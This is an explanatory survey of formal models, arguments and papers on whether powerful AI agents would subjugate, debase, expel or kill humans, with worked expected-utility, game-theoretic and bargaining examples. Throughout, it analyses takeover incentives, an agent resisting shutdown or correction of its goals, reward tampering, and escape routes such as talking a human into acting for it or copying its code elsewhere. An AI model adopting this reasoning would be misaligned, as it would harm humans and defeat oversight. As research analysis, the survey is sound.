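# Modelling whether artificial agents would subjugate, debase or expel humans

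## What these models are and what they can show

Researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy use explicit models to work out whether powerful artificial agents would dominate humans. An agent here is an artificial system, or a population of them, that acts to bring about a goal. It might subjugate humans by controlling their decisions or taking what they produce without their consent. It might debase them by making their living conditions, status or abilities much worse than they were before the agent existed. Or it might expel them from land, resources or institutions they used to control. A model can be as simple as a list of premises or as technical as a set of theorems about bargaining. Either way, its author has to state the agent's goal and what each side can do, then derive what follows.

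No artificial agent has ever been strong enough to overpower humanity, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often such agents would subjugate people. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) argues that people should not test directly whether AI would cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it would not, and the same reasoning applies to subjugation. Less direct tests are also dangerous, though less so, because they typically require someone to build powerful AI, which raises the risk if the risk is real. Observing weaker systems is safer, but we need a theory connecting weak systems to strong ones before we can apply the findings to the latter.

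A model can also help to locate where experts disagree. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp thinks that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The "extinction" camp thinks that humanity will lose control of the AI itself. The third camp expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the existing order. The first two camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but they make different assumptions about whether its operators could keep it under control. In *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, the economics blog Marginal Revolution complained that people who predict doom had been slow to supply serious models, and added that the aim was to build a literature in which no single paper has the final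 word.

### The basic tools

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an intermediate goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve the final goal. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the example of a machine that maximises paperclips. Obtaining zinc, which humans own, becomes an intermediate goal because the machine can use it to make paperclips. Even an innocent final goal can lead to intermediate goals like this. For example, a system whose job is to clean a factory will do it better if it can amass supplies.

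*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats preferences as a summary of what the members of a population reliably do, so words like "want" and "prefer" don't imply an inner life. Here, an agent prefers zinc to copper if it regularly takes the zinc when it could have either.

Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by the agent's preferences. When outcomes are uncertain, modellers usually assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the paperclip machine gets 5 from buying zinc, 10 from a theft that goes unpunished, and −20 from a theft that humans punish. If the chance of punishment is 30%, theft has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so the machine buys. If the chance falls to 10%, theft has an expected utility of 0.9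 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so the machine steals, even though its goals haven't changed.

When payoffs arrive over time, a model also needs a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. An agent that receives 1 unit every period for ever, starting now, values the whole stream at 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 units if γ is 0.99 and 2 if γ is 0.5. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) adds a probability p, in each period, that humans switch the agent off permanently, which lowers the value of the stream to 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). A shutdown risk of 1% per period cuts that value from 100 units to about 50 for the patient agent (γ = 0.99), but only from 2 to 1.98 for the impatient one (γ = 0.5), which therefore has little to gain by fighting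 to prevent shutdown.

The models so far treat humans as part of the agent's environment. By contrast, a game has at least two players, and what each one gets depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In Thompson's simplest game, the agent first chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and humans then choose whether to impose a sanction. The agent does best from unpunished theft, next best from trade, and worst from punished theft. One solves such a game by working backwards from the last choice. If humans would lose less from imposing the sanction than from the theft, they will impose it. The agent can foresee this, so it trades. If they would lose more from the sanction, they will accept the theft, and the agent steals.

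Working backwards matters because the bare definition of equilibrium allows outcomes that rest on empty threats. Suppose imposing the sanction would harm humans more than the theft would, but they vow to impose it anyway, and the agent therefore trades. Neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone, because the agent would be sanctioned if it stole, and humans lose nothing from a sanction they never have to impose. So this counts as an equilibrium, even though humans would have no reason to keep their vow if the agent did steal. Game theorists discard such equilibria and call the remaining ones "subgame-perfect". Much in the field therefore depends on credible sanctions, meaning punishments that humans could carry out and would find worth carrying out.

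The last two concepts, validity and soundness, come from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, suppose someone argues that every agent that needs zinc will steal it, and that the paperclip machine needs zinc, so the paperclip machine will steal zinc. This argument is valid, but it is unsound if even one agent that needs zinc buys it instead because that is cheaper.

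### Five kinds of model

The plainest kind is the numbered argument, and what comes out of it is an implication: if the premises hold, so does the conclusion. Mohseni uses one against the hope that humans and AI will remain partners because each needs the other. In paraphrase it runs:

- (P1) The partnership lasts only while AI leaves humans better off than they were before it existed.
- (P2) AI leaves humans better off only if they have enough leverage over it, or it is sufficiently aligned with them.
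- (P3) As AI grows more capable, humans cease to have enough leverage.
- (C1) So, as AI grows more capable, the partnership lasts only as long as the AI stays sufficiently aligned.

Leverage means what humans can withhold from the AI or the penalties they can impose on it, and alignment means how much weight its goals give to what humans want. Mohseni also identifies what kind of claim each premise is, which shows anyone who disputes C1 where they could object. P1 is a definition, P2 is a theorem in a mathematical model, and P3 is an assumption that Mohseni defends but does not prove.

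A single-agent decision problem has one chooser and treats everything else, humans included, as fixed probabilities and penalties. Solving it shows what the agent has an incentive to do. In Saklakov's version, the agent can stay under human control and keep risking shutdown, or seize control and incur a one-time penalty. Saklakov subtracts the expected utility of staying from that of seizing control. A positive difference means the agent has an incentive to confront humans. The difference does not measure the chance that a confrontation would succeed, because the model assumes that every takeover succeeds.

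When humans can respond to what the agent does, the problem becomes a game and the output is an equilibrium, such as the trade or the theft in Thompson's example. An equilibrium describes how both sides behave, and changing a single payoff can change it. In that example, even if the agent's goals and strength stay the same, it can switch from trading to stealing because humans now lose more by imposing sanctions.

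Bargaining models predict how two sides will divide resources, without modelling the moves that lead to the division. The main input is the disagreement point, which is what each side would get if bargaining failed. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, the two sides choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over that point. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and that without a deal the agent would end up with 60 and humans with 10. If humans get x, the product is (x − 10)(40 − x), which is largest at x = 25. The agent gets 75, and each side is 15 better off than it would be without a deal. Now suppose that humans had 40 before the agent existed. The deal is peaceful and wastes nothing, and both sides accept it, but humans still end up with 15 less than they had. Mohseni's model, which uses a more general form of Nash's solution, is designed to study this gap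 between what bargaining guarantees humans and what they had before.

To build a probability tree, an author breaks an outcome into steps, estimates the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these chances together. If there is an 80% chance that someone builds a dangerous kind of system, a 50% chance that it then seeks power, and a 25% chance that it then succeeds, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10%. The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5%. Low-end and high-end estimates for the same premises give results from about 1% to about 40%, so such numbers are quite uncertain.

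Many papers combine several kinds of model. Mohseni's bargaining model produces P2, which is then a premise in the numbered argument. Carlsmith's tree is a numbered argument with a percentage on each line.

### Can anyone predict a more capable agent?

All five kinds of model assume that humans can say something about what an agent far more capable than themselves would do. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers who seriously tried to extrapolate technology had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

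Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. Someone who could predict its decisions could make the same ones, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which is impossible by definition. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same argument about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying the predicted moves.

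The proof rules out only foreseeing *every* decision, which is less than its conclusion may suggest. A weak chess player can still foresee many of a champion's moves, such as the recapture of a queen. Yampolskiy accepts this, claiming only that we cannot precisely and consistently predict specific actions, which leaves room for statistical prediction that beats chance. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that the argument also fails in domains simple and closed enough for humans to know the best play already. Noughts and crosses is such a domain, and so is Thompson's two-move game, which anyone can solve with a pencil however clever the agent is.

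The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to find moves that a model leaves out. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a powerful robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot might rub out the chalk, talk a human into acting for it, or upload a copy of its code to a nearby computer. A model with only two options, staying put or stepping over the line, would be easy to solve but would miss all of these.

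A well-known reply to the unpredictability argument is that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a novice watching Garry Kasparov, then one of the world's best chess players, play an ordinary grandmaster. The novice can't predict either player's next move, and would make the same guess for both, but can say with some confidence that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't tell which way the car will turn at the next junction, but knows where it will end up.

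*Vingean uncertainty* makes this more precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your predictions for each move are therefore the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably better than the ones you saw, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your forecast of the result must therefore be based on something other than your forecasts of the moves.

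One reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* found nothing mysterious in being able to predict a system's result without being able to predict its actions. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you know roughly what the temperature will be, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The system selects its actions for their result, so the result stays steady while the actions vary.

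Predicting what an agent will bring about requires knowing its goal. Somebody set the thermostat and knows the setting, and in chess the rules supply the goal. Yudkowsky's prediction that a friend will get a visitor to the airport requires that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the streets. If the friend secretly wanted the visitor to stay another week, the same skill and knowledge would make the visitor miss the flight just as reliably. An artificial agent's goal is often the very thing in dispute, and Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, or not precisely. Calling an agent misaligned does not identify its goals, since the term means only that they give little or no weight to what humans want.

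People can model such agents without knowing what goals they will have. Thompson stipulates a goal, making paperclips, and gives human welfare a weight of zero. Mohseni treats the agent's concern for humans as a parameter from 0 to 1 and examines how the bargain changes as it varies. Others rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any goal would lead to some of the same behaviour. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that humans could predict a great deal from the values they put into the system. That is true if the values take hold as intended, which people who worry about misalignment doubt.

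### Conditional conclusions and forecasts

Most results from these models are conditional, because the goal and much else are assumed. Kovarik and colleagues study the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They separate this from the prediction that AI will in fact cause extinction, and remark that a person sceptical of AI risk could accept the hypothesis, since real systems may never pursue a goal that hard. Similarly, Saklakov finds that a far-sighted agent has a strong incentive to confront humans, but turning this into a forecast would require knowing how far-sighted an actual system will be.

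Turning a conditional into a forecast requires a probability for its premises. If a valid argument's premises have a 10% chance of all being true, its conclusion has at least a 10% chance. The chance may be higher because the same outcome can come about in other ways, so refuting one premise does not refute the conclusion. Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes that run through misaligned power-seeking, which excludes, for instance, those caused by AI systems empowering human actors in the wrong ways.

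Conditional results that sound opposed can also both be correct. Thompson derives that an agent will trade if it faces a credible sanction. Mohseni derives that humans who have lost their leverage stay better off than before AI only if the agent is aligned with them. A credible sanction is a form of leverage, so the two results apply to different cases. People can still disagree about whether humans will keep that leverage in the actual world, which no theorem in either paper settles.

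## Defining the outcome: subjugation, debasement and expulsion

A modeller has to decide what would count as domination before working out whether an agent would dominate humans. "AI takes over" could describe a world where machines govern and everyone is comfortable, one where people work under guard, or one with no people. An argument that an agent would bring about one of these worlds may not support the claim that it would bring about another.

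### Power to act and power over others

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power *to* do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, while power *over* others is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Bales argues that people confuse the two when they reason that one side gains power only at another's expense, and so that humans must lose out if AI systems become very powerful. Illegitimate power over people disempowers them by definition, but power to do things can grow on all sides at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients who recover can also do more than before.

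The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. This is a reason to seek the power to do things, but concluding that humans would lose as a result requires a further premise. Bales offers two candidates.

One argument is that the agent would seek power over humans as a means to its goals, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. This requires the agent to be in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to control humans but not so strong that it has nothing to gain from their work and nothing to fear from their anger. The zone may not exist, because any system able to control humans might already be too strong to have a reason to do so. If it does exist, AI that improves gradually would probably pass through it.

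The other possible route is that the agent would gain or use power in ways that happen to leave humans worse off. Gaining resources doesn't always harm others, since a new mining technique can leave everyone with more metal, but theft leaves the victim with less, and a rush for scarce resources can do the same. This route doesn't need a Goldilocks zone, because an agent may want land whether or not the people living on it are useful or dangerous. But for humans to lose a great deal to a single agent, its goals must be very hard to satisfy. Bales contrasts a system that has to advise on one share trade within the next minute with one that has to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit. The first needs few resources, while the second can always use more. Systems that each need few resources could still deprive humans of what they need if there were enough of them.

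Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than humans and pursue unbounded goals, but considers the existing arguments for those premises speculative.

### Four outcomes and how to record them

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over humans. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good daily lives, with food, shelter and friendships. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation. These terms help organise the argument, but they are hard to put into a model because they depend on contested judgements. For example, if an agent directs people's work by paying them wages, one could dispute whether it dominates them, because it acts for its own ends but the workers benefit.

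Subjugation, debasement, expulsion and extinction are narrower, and a model can record each with a single variable:

- Subjugation: the share of human output that the agent takes without consent.
- Debasement: human welfare divided by its pre-AI level.
- Expulsion: of the land, resources and institutions that humans previously used or ran, the share still open to them.
- Extinction: population, which is zero when no humans are left.

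A few invented worlds show that these variables can move separately. The table sets welfare and population at 1 before AI.

| World | Output taken | Welfare | Resources still open | Population | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich subjects | 60% | 4 | 100% | 1 | Subjugation |
| Poisoned neighbours | 0% | 0.4 | 100% | 1 | Debasement |
| Comfortable exiles | 0% | 1.5 | 20% | 1 | Expulsion |
| Labour camps | 70% | 0.3 | 20% | 0.6 | Subjugation, debasement and expulsion |
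| Empty Earth | – | – | – | 0 | Extinction |

In the world of rich subjects, output has grown tenfold, so people consume four times as much as before even though the agent takes 60% of what they make. The poisoned neighbours keep their land and everything they produce, but pollution from the agent's factories ruins their health. The comfortable exiles run their own lives and buy cheap machine-made goods, but the agent has fenced off four-fifths of the land they used to live on.

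The share of output taken doesn't measure control over people's decisions, which is part of subjugation. It would be zero for an agent that let people keep all their earnings but chose their jobs, spouses and governments. Modelling that kind of control requires another variable. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use an index of human agency, which runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). They define agency as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules that govern AI, and they don't claim that anyone can yet measure it precisely. Averages can also hide who suffers. Average welfare could quadruple while most people become poorer, if a small group that owns the machines gains enough.

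Control over AI systems is also distinct from these variables. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. The variables also do not measure "situational disempowerment". *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, uses that term for cases in which a user's picture of reality becomes distorted, or their judgements and actions stop being authentically their own. Researchers can look for this in a single chat transcript, but even frequent cases would not show that AI systems had taken people's output or land.

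Expulsion and disenfranchisement are also measured against different baselines. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Humans would be disenfranchised, because they would lack influence they could otherwise have had, but not expelled, because they never used the rest of the galaxy.

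The outcome a model records also depends on when the model stops. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the survivors of a war live pleasant, entertaining lives under AI rule. The AI systems then build a robot economy that has no use for humans, and begin to harvest humans for fuel and building materials. A model that stopped before the harvest would record only subjugation, with high welfare. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanence as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. They also point out that a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. Since people are spread across the globe and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, anyone who forecasts extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors.

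### Standards of harm

Whether an outcome harms humans depends on what one compares it with. Humans left with 30% of the world's resources could still be better off than before AI if AI made those resources far more productive. Mohseni gives humans a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of all resources and s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans held everything and s was 1, so the pre-AI baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63.

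If humans have 30% of resources and productivity rises tenfold, sx is 3 and the payoff is about 0.95, so they are better off than before. If productivity only doubles, sx is 0.6 and the payoff is about 0.45, so they are worse off. Humans match the baseline when sx is 1, so a 30% share is enough once productivity has risen by a factor of about 3.3.

The disagreement point gives a more lenient test. Mohseni assumes that if bargaining failed, humans would lose some fraction of their baseline payoff, through fighting or through losing land, energy and materials to the AI. If they lost half, their payoff would be about 0.32. A 30% share is worth more than this even when productivity only doubles, so humans would accept the deal although it leaves them worse off than before AI. Similarly, a person facing an armed robber does better by handing over a wallet than by refusing. The disagreement point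 is useful for predicting which deals people will accept, but using it to test for harm would class every deal they accept willingly as harmless.

Someone who cares about rights would ask how the agent came to hold the other 70%. If it seized land that belonged to humans, it wronged them whether productivity doubled or rose tenfold, because making people richer does not replace their consent. If humans sold the land freely, they may have no complaint, even if the sale turned out badly.

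A standard of fair shares depends on who is entitled to a share. Mohseni notes that such a standard would judge some outcomes differently, but does not develop one. If only humans have a claim, 30% is far too little. If AI systems have moral claims equal to humans' and outnumber them nine to one, equal shares would give humans 10%, so 30% is generous. Bales makes a related point about influence. Once a mixed civilisation existed, it might be just for AI systems to have most of it if they had moral status and outnumbered humans, but it wouldn't follow that humans should want to create such a civilisation.

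Whether an outcome looks good or bad can also depend on the standard used to judge it. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, rates several futures described by the physicist Max Tegmark. A "benevolent dictator" AI, which governs and controls humans for their own benefit, gets the rating "good". A "zookeeper" AI, which keeps some humans alive and cares for them to an extent, gets "very bad". The difference makes sense if the standard is welfare. But if nobody agreed to be governed, both AIs subjugate humans, and someone who cares about rights would object to both.

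### Which outcome would an agent prefer?

Van Belle argues that slavery would probably be a poor way for a superintelligence to get work done. Robots would be cheaper and more reliable for physical labour, and a superintelligence would not need humans for mental labour. The premise is that machine work costs less than human work, including the cost of feeding and guarding the workers. That could be false for an agent in Bales's Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to overpower people but still needs them.

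An agent may do better by trading with humans than by using force. Bales notes that nations often trade for what they want because war harms even the winner. Humans under attack could try to shut the agent down, use whatever AI systems they still controlled, or ally with the agent's rivals. This argument holds only if humans can make an attack risky or damaging for the agent. In Thompson's model, a patient agent that humans can neither punish nor escape taxes them instead of stealing everything, so that they keep producing.

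These arguments count against forced labour more than against subjugation. Van Belle suggests cleverer ways to secure human inputs, including "happy pills", manipulation and brainwashing, but these would all still give the agent control over people's decisions. Even if human labour were worthless to it, an agent might also want control to protect itself, provided humans could still threaten it. Bales points out that the controls might be light, since it could be enough to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. But an agent with an unbounded goal might suppress even minor interference, because any interference slightly reduces how far it achieves the goal.

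An agent would seldom have a reason to want humans to be poor or sick, so debasement is more likely to be a side effect than a goal. It might even happen without any agent choosing it, since people could lose influence and then income by gradually handing decisions over to machines. Van Belle expects a sufficiently advanced AI to be able to keep humans happy or well using negligible resources, but the argument lacks the premise that the AI would have some reason to do so. Mohseni agrees that economic growth makes humans easy to satisfy, but replies that an AI that doesn't need, fear or care about humans still loses something by leaving them any resources.

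The argument against expecting expulsion is that an agent could find resources elsewhere. Van Belle thinks it could easily get computing infrastructure and energy without taking them from humans, and that outer space might be a better source in the long run. If even selfish humans set aside large tracts of land for conservation, an advanced AI might do the same. Outside resources would protect humans only if they were easy enough to obtain and the agent was satisfied with them. An agent with an insatiable goal would want farmland as well as asteroids. It might not have to seize the farmland, because it could outbid humans for it.

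In the forum discussion *But why would the AI kill us?*, one argument for killing humans is that they would remain a threat: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Living humans might build another AI, so the agent would have to watch them indefinitely. Suppose guarding them uses 1 unit of resources per period forever, starting now, and killing them all uses 40 units once. With a discount factor of 0.99, guarding uses a discounted total of 100 units, so the agent would kill them. With a discount factor of 0.5, the total is only 2, so it would guard them. Patience therefore favours killing in this example, although it makes Thompson's agent gentler. If humans also produced something worth 0.8 units to the agent each period, the patient agent's net total for guarding them would fall to 20, and it would let them live. The argument for killing therefore requires that humans stay dangerous,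 that killing them uses few resources, and that they are worth little to the agent alive.

An agent might also kill humans for the matter in their bodies. *But why would the AI kill us?*, the essay that opened the discussion, argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. It adds that horses outlived their economic usefulness because some humans like having them around, and that humans would likewise be safe if the AI liked having them around more than whatever it could make from their atoms. One reply estimates that killing humans would increase the AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Very little concern for humans might therefore be enough to make an AI spare them, though a small concern doesn't always lead an agent to set aside a small share of its resources.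 If an agent's utility is a weighted sum, and each unit of resources always adds more to it when spent on factories than on humans, the agent will spend everything on factories, even if it gives humans some weight.

The same reply still puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, partly because expanding industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt adds that strategies that kill many people might make a takeover more likely to succeed. But even a misaligned AI might care slightly about keeping humans alive, or expect other powerful parties, such as aliens it might meet, to compensate it for doing so. Industrial expansion would kill people if these motives were too weak to justify what the AI would have to give up to keep them alive.

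In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that humans would die passively as industry expanded around them, because they would fight back unless the AI had disempowered them completely and almost at once. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and thinks anything in between is much less likely.

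## Stating what the agent wants and how it plans

Whether an agent would trade with humans, guard them or take their farmland depends on what the modeller assumes about its goals and reasoning. In the essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith lists what must be true of an AI before it would "go rogue", meaning seek power in ways its developers did not intend:

- Agency: The AI compares plans by their likely results, and this planning drives its behaviour. It sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers include going rogue.
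- Motivation: It cares about causing some outcome in the world, and looks far enough ahead to have time to gain power and then use it.
- Incentives: Given everything it cares about and all its options, going rogue is better overall than its best alternative.

An AI can fail to meet any of these conditions. A language model might write a good business plan without choosing words for their predicted effects. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not have time to use stolen computing power.

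Carlsmith expects companies to build agents that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or come close, because a good AI employee would need to meet them. The time horizon is harder to judge. Few customers need an AI that plans for the entire future, but some will want one that can grow a company over five years. An AI might also acquire a long horizon by accident, for example by interpreting "avoid harm" to include harm in the distant future.

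Carlsmith finds the case for the incentive condition much less clear, and illustrates the condition with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. Her decision depends on her chance of success and on four attitudes: how content she is with her job (satisfaction), how much she wants the money if she has to live on the run (ambition), how much she minds lying and stealing (inhibition), and how much she fears failing (failure aversion). Suppose the job is worth 4 to her, the money 10, the lying and stealing −3, and failure −6. With a 50% chance of success, theft has an expected utility of 0.5 × (10 − 3) + 0.5 × (−6) = 0.5, which is less than 4, so she keeps her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above about 77%.

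Classic arguments for AI takeover assume an AI that can take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI can ignore the risk of failure, because it would almost never fail, and it can probably find a route that avoids anything it is inhibited about doing. Its choice then depends only on whether it values the power more than its best alternative, and almost any AI with some use for more power would. For a weaker AI, a modeller has to estimate all five quantities.

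### Does the agent have to maximise expected utility?

The "coherence argument" is a common defence of treating agents as expected-utility maximisers. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It would pay a little to swap its apple for a quince, then the quince for a pear, then the pear for an apple, ending up with the same fruit and less money. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple would have to score higher than itself.

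The general argument has two premises. The first is that any agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a "dominated" strategy, one that is worse by its own standards than another it could have followed. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that sufficiently advanced agents will act as expected-utility maximisers.

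Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem establishes the first premise. One way to resist the premise is to question completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent might have no preference between a painting and a piano, and still have none when someone adds $10 to the piano. It isn't indifferent, because then it would prefer the piano with the $10 to the painting. It might swap the piano and $10 for the painting, and then the painting for the piano alone, losing $10. But it can avoid this loss, without having a utility function, by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. A defender of the coherence argument could reply that advanced agents would fill such gaps in their preferences, but this needs a separate argument.

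AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* attributes another objection to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, which is that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. Calling an agent an expected-utility maximiser therefore doesn't imply that it would seek power. The modeller must also assume that its utility depends on something that power helps to bring about. The article still argues that coherence considerations push AI systems towards pursuing goals, and an agent that keeps paying to swap fruit has a reason to change its preferences.

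These objections weaken the claim that advanced agents must be maximisers, but an agent doesn't have to be one to be dangerous. Carlsmith assumes only that the AI considers how likely different results are and gives more weight to the likelier ones. The employee could have no settled preference between paintings and pianos and still steal the money. Some gaps in an agent's preferences might make it safer, though. If it had no preference about when humans shut it down, it would have no reason to resist.

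### Can a highly intelligent agent have any goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, ask readers to imagine pleading with an AI that is about to turn them into paperclips. Readers could save themselves by pointing out an error in its arithmetic. Otherwise, the only argument that would matter to it is that sparing them would eventually lead to more paperclips.

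The orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on a very clever AI to decide that making paperclips is pointless. Making an AI capable doesn't guarantee that it has any particular final goal. From this, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes only that developers shouldn't be *extremely* confident before deployment that an AI lacks tendencies that most goals would produce.

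But the thesis is about which agents are possible, and doesn't show that dangerous ones are likely. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, repeats a comparison by the researcher Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is a poor reason to expect a manufacturer's cars to fail. Similarly, facts about most possible goals matter less if developers can select the goals they want. Whether they can is an empirical question, and the answer also affects how much we can conclude from theorems about what most goals would lead an agent to do.

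*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to think that intelligence and values are connected in animals, but it is weaker evidence about AI systems, which developers can train for other purposes. Even if intelligence always brought some concern for survival, that would give an AI a motive to resist shutdown without giving it a reason to care about people.

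### Would an agent rewrite its own goal?

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a superintelligence built by human designers would end up inert. In his example, a program solves a puzzle by sliding numbered blocks into order. It loses a point for each move and gains 100 points if it solves the puzzle. The quickest solution takes two moves, so the program can score at most 98. But if it can rewrite its utility function, it can give every arrangement of the blocks a score of infinity, after which it has no reason to move them. Designers could try to protect the function, but Menezes argues that a superintelligence could, by definition, defeat any human protection.

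He makes an exception for AI systems that evolve, because evolution eliminates those that stop trying to persist. He also thinks strong protection could make a designed AI more dangerous, because the longer the AI takes to reach its own utility function, the more time it has to do harm in pursuit of the original goal or to start an evolutionary process.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had already published the main answer a few months earlier. They imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum for ever. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

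- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future situation with whatever utility function it will have at the time. It uses the bug, because it will then give everything full marks.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its current function but doesn't foresee that rewriting it would change its later behaviour. It is indifferent to the bug, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its current function and does foresee the change. It leaves the bug alone, because its rewritten self would stop trying to win at chess.

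In the sliding puzzle, a realistic agent would value solving it at 98 and leaving the blocks out of order at no more than 0, so Menezes's conclusion assumes a hedonistic agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent starting with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved the weaker result that at least one optimal policy leaves the utility function unchanged.

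Real systems may not be realistic agents in this sense. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the proof: the agent uses a model of the world to judge future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how changing itself would affect its behaviour, and that utility function doesn't favour such changes. Some common kinds of learning system break the first or second assumption, and a utility function that the agent learns from experience may break the third.

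Even if an agent did rewrite its goal, it might not become inert. Everitt and colleagues warn that a hedonistic agent could turn into a "survival agent", which cares only about staying switched on to keep receiving its perfect score. A patient survival agent would have a strong reason to resist shutdown. It would have no such reason if its new function also gave the maximum score for being switched off, as Menezes's does.

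A modeller must also decide whether the agent's goal is about the world or about its own reward signal. Miller and colleagues discuss an AI that appears to want some result but discovers that it can tamper with the internal counter that measures progress. They say that people were mistaken about its goal, which was always to make the counter's number as large as possible. The proof about realistic agents doesn't rule out a related kind of tampering, in which a chess AI that wants high reward could leave its utility function alone and hack the chess program to report wins.

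An agent that preserves its goal, as in the best answer to Menezes, is also harder for humans to correct. If developers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to replace the function, for the same reason that it ignores the bug.

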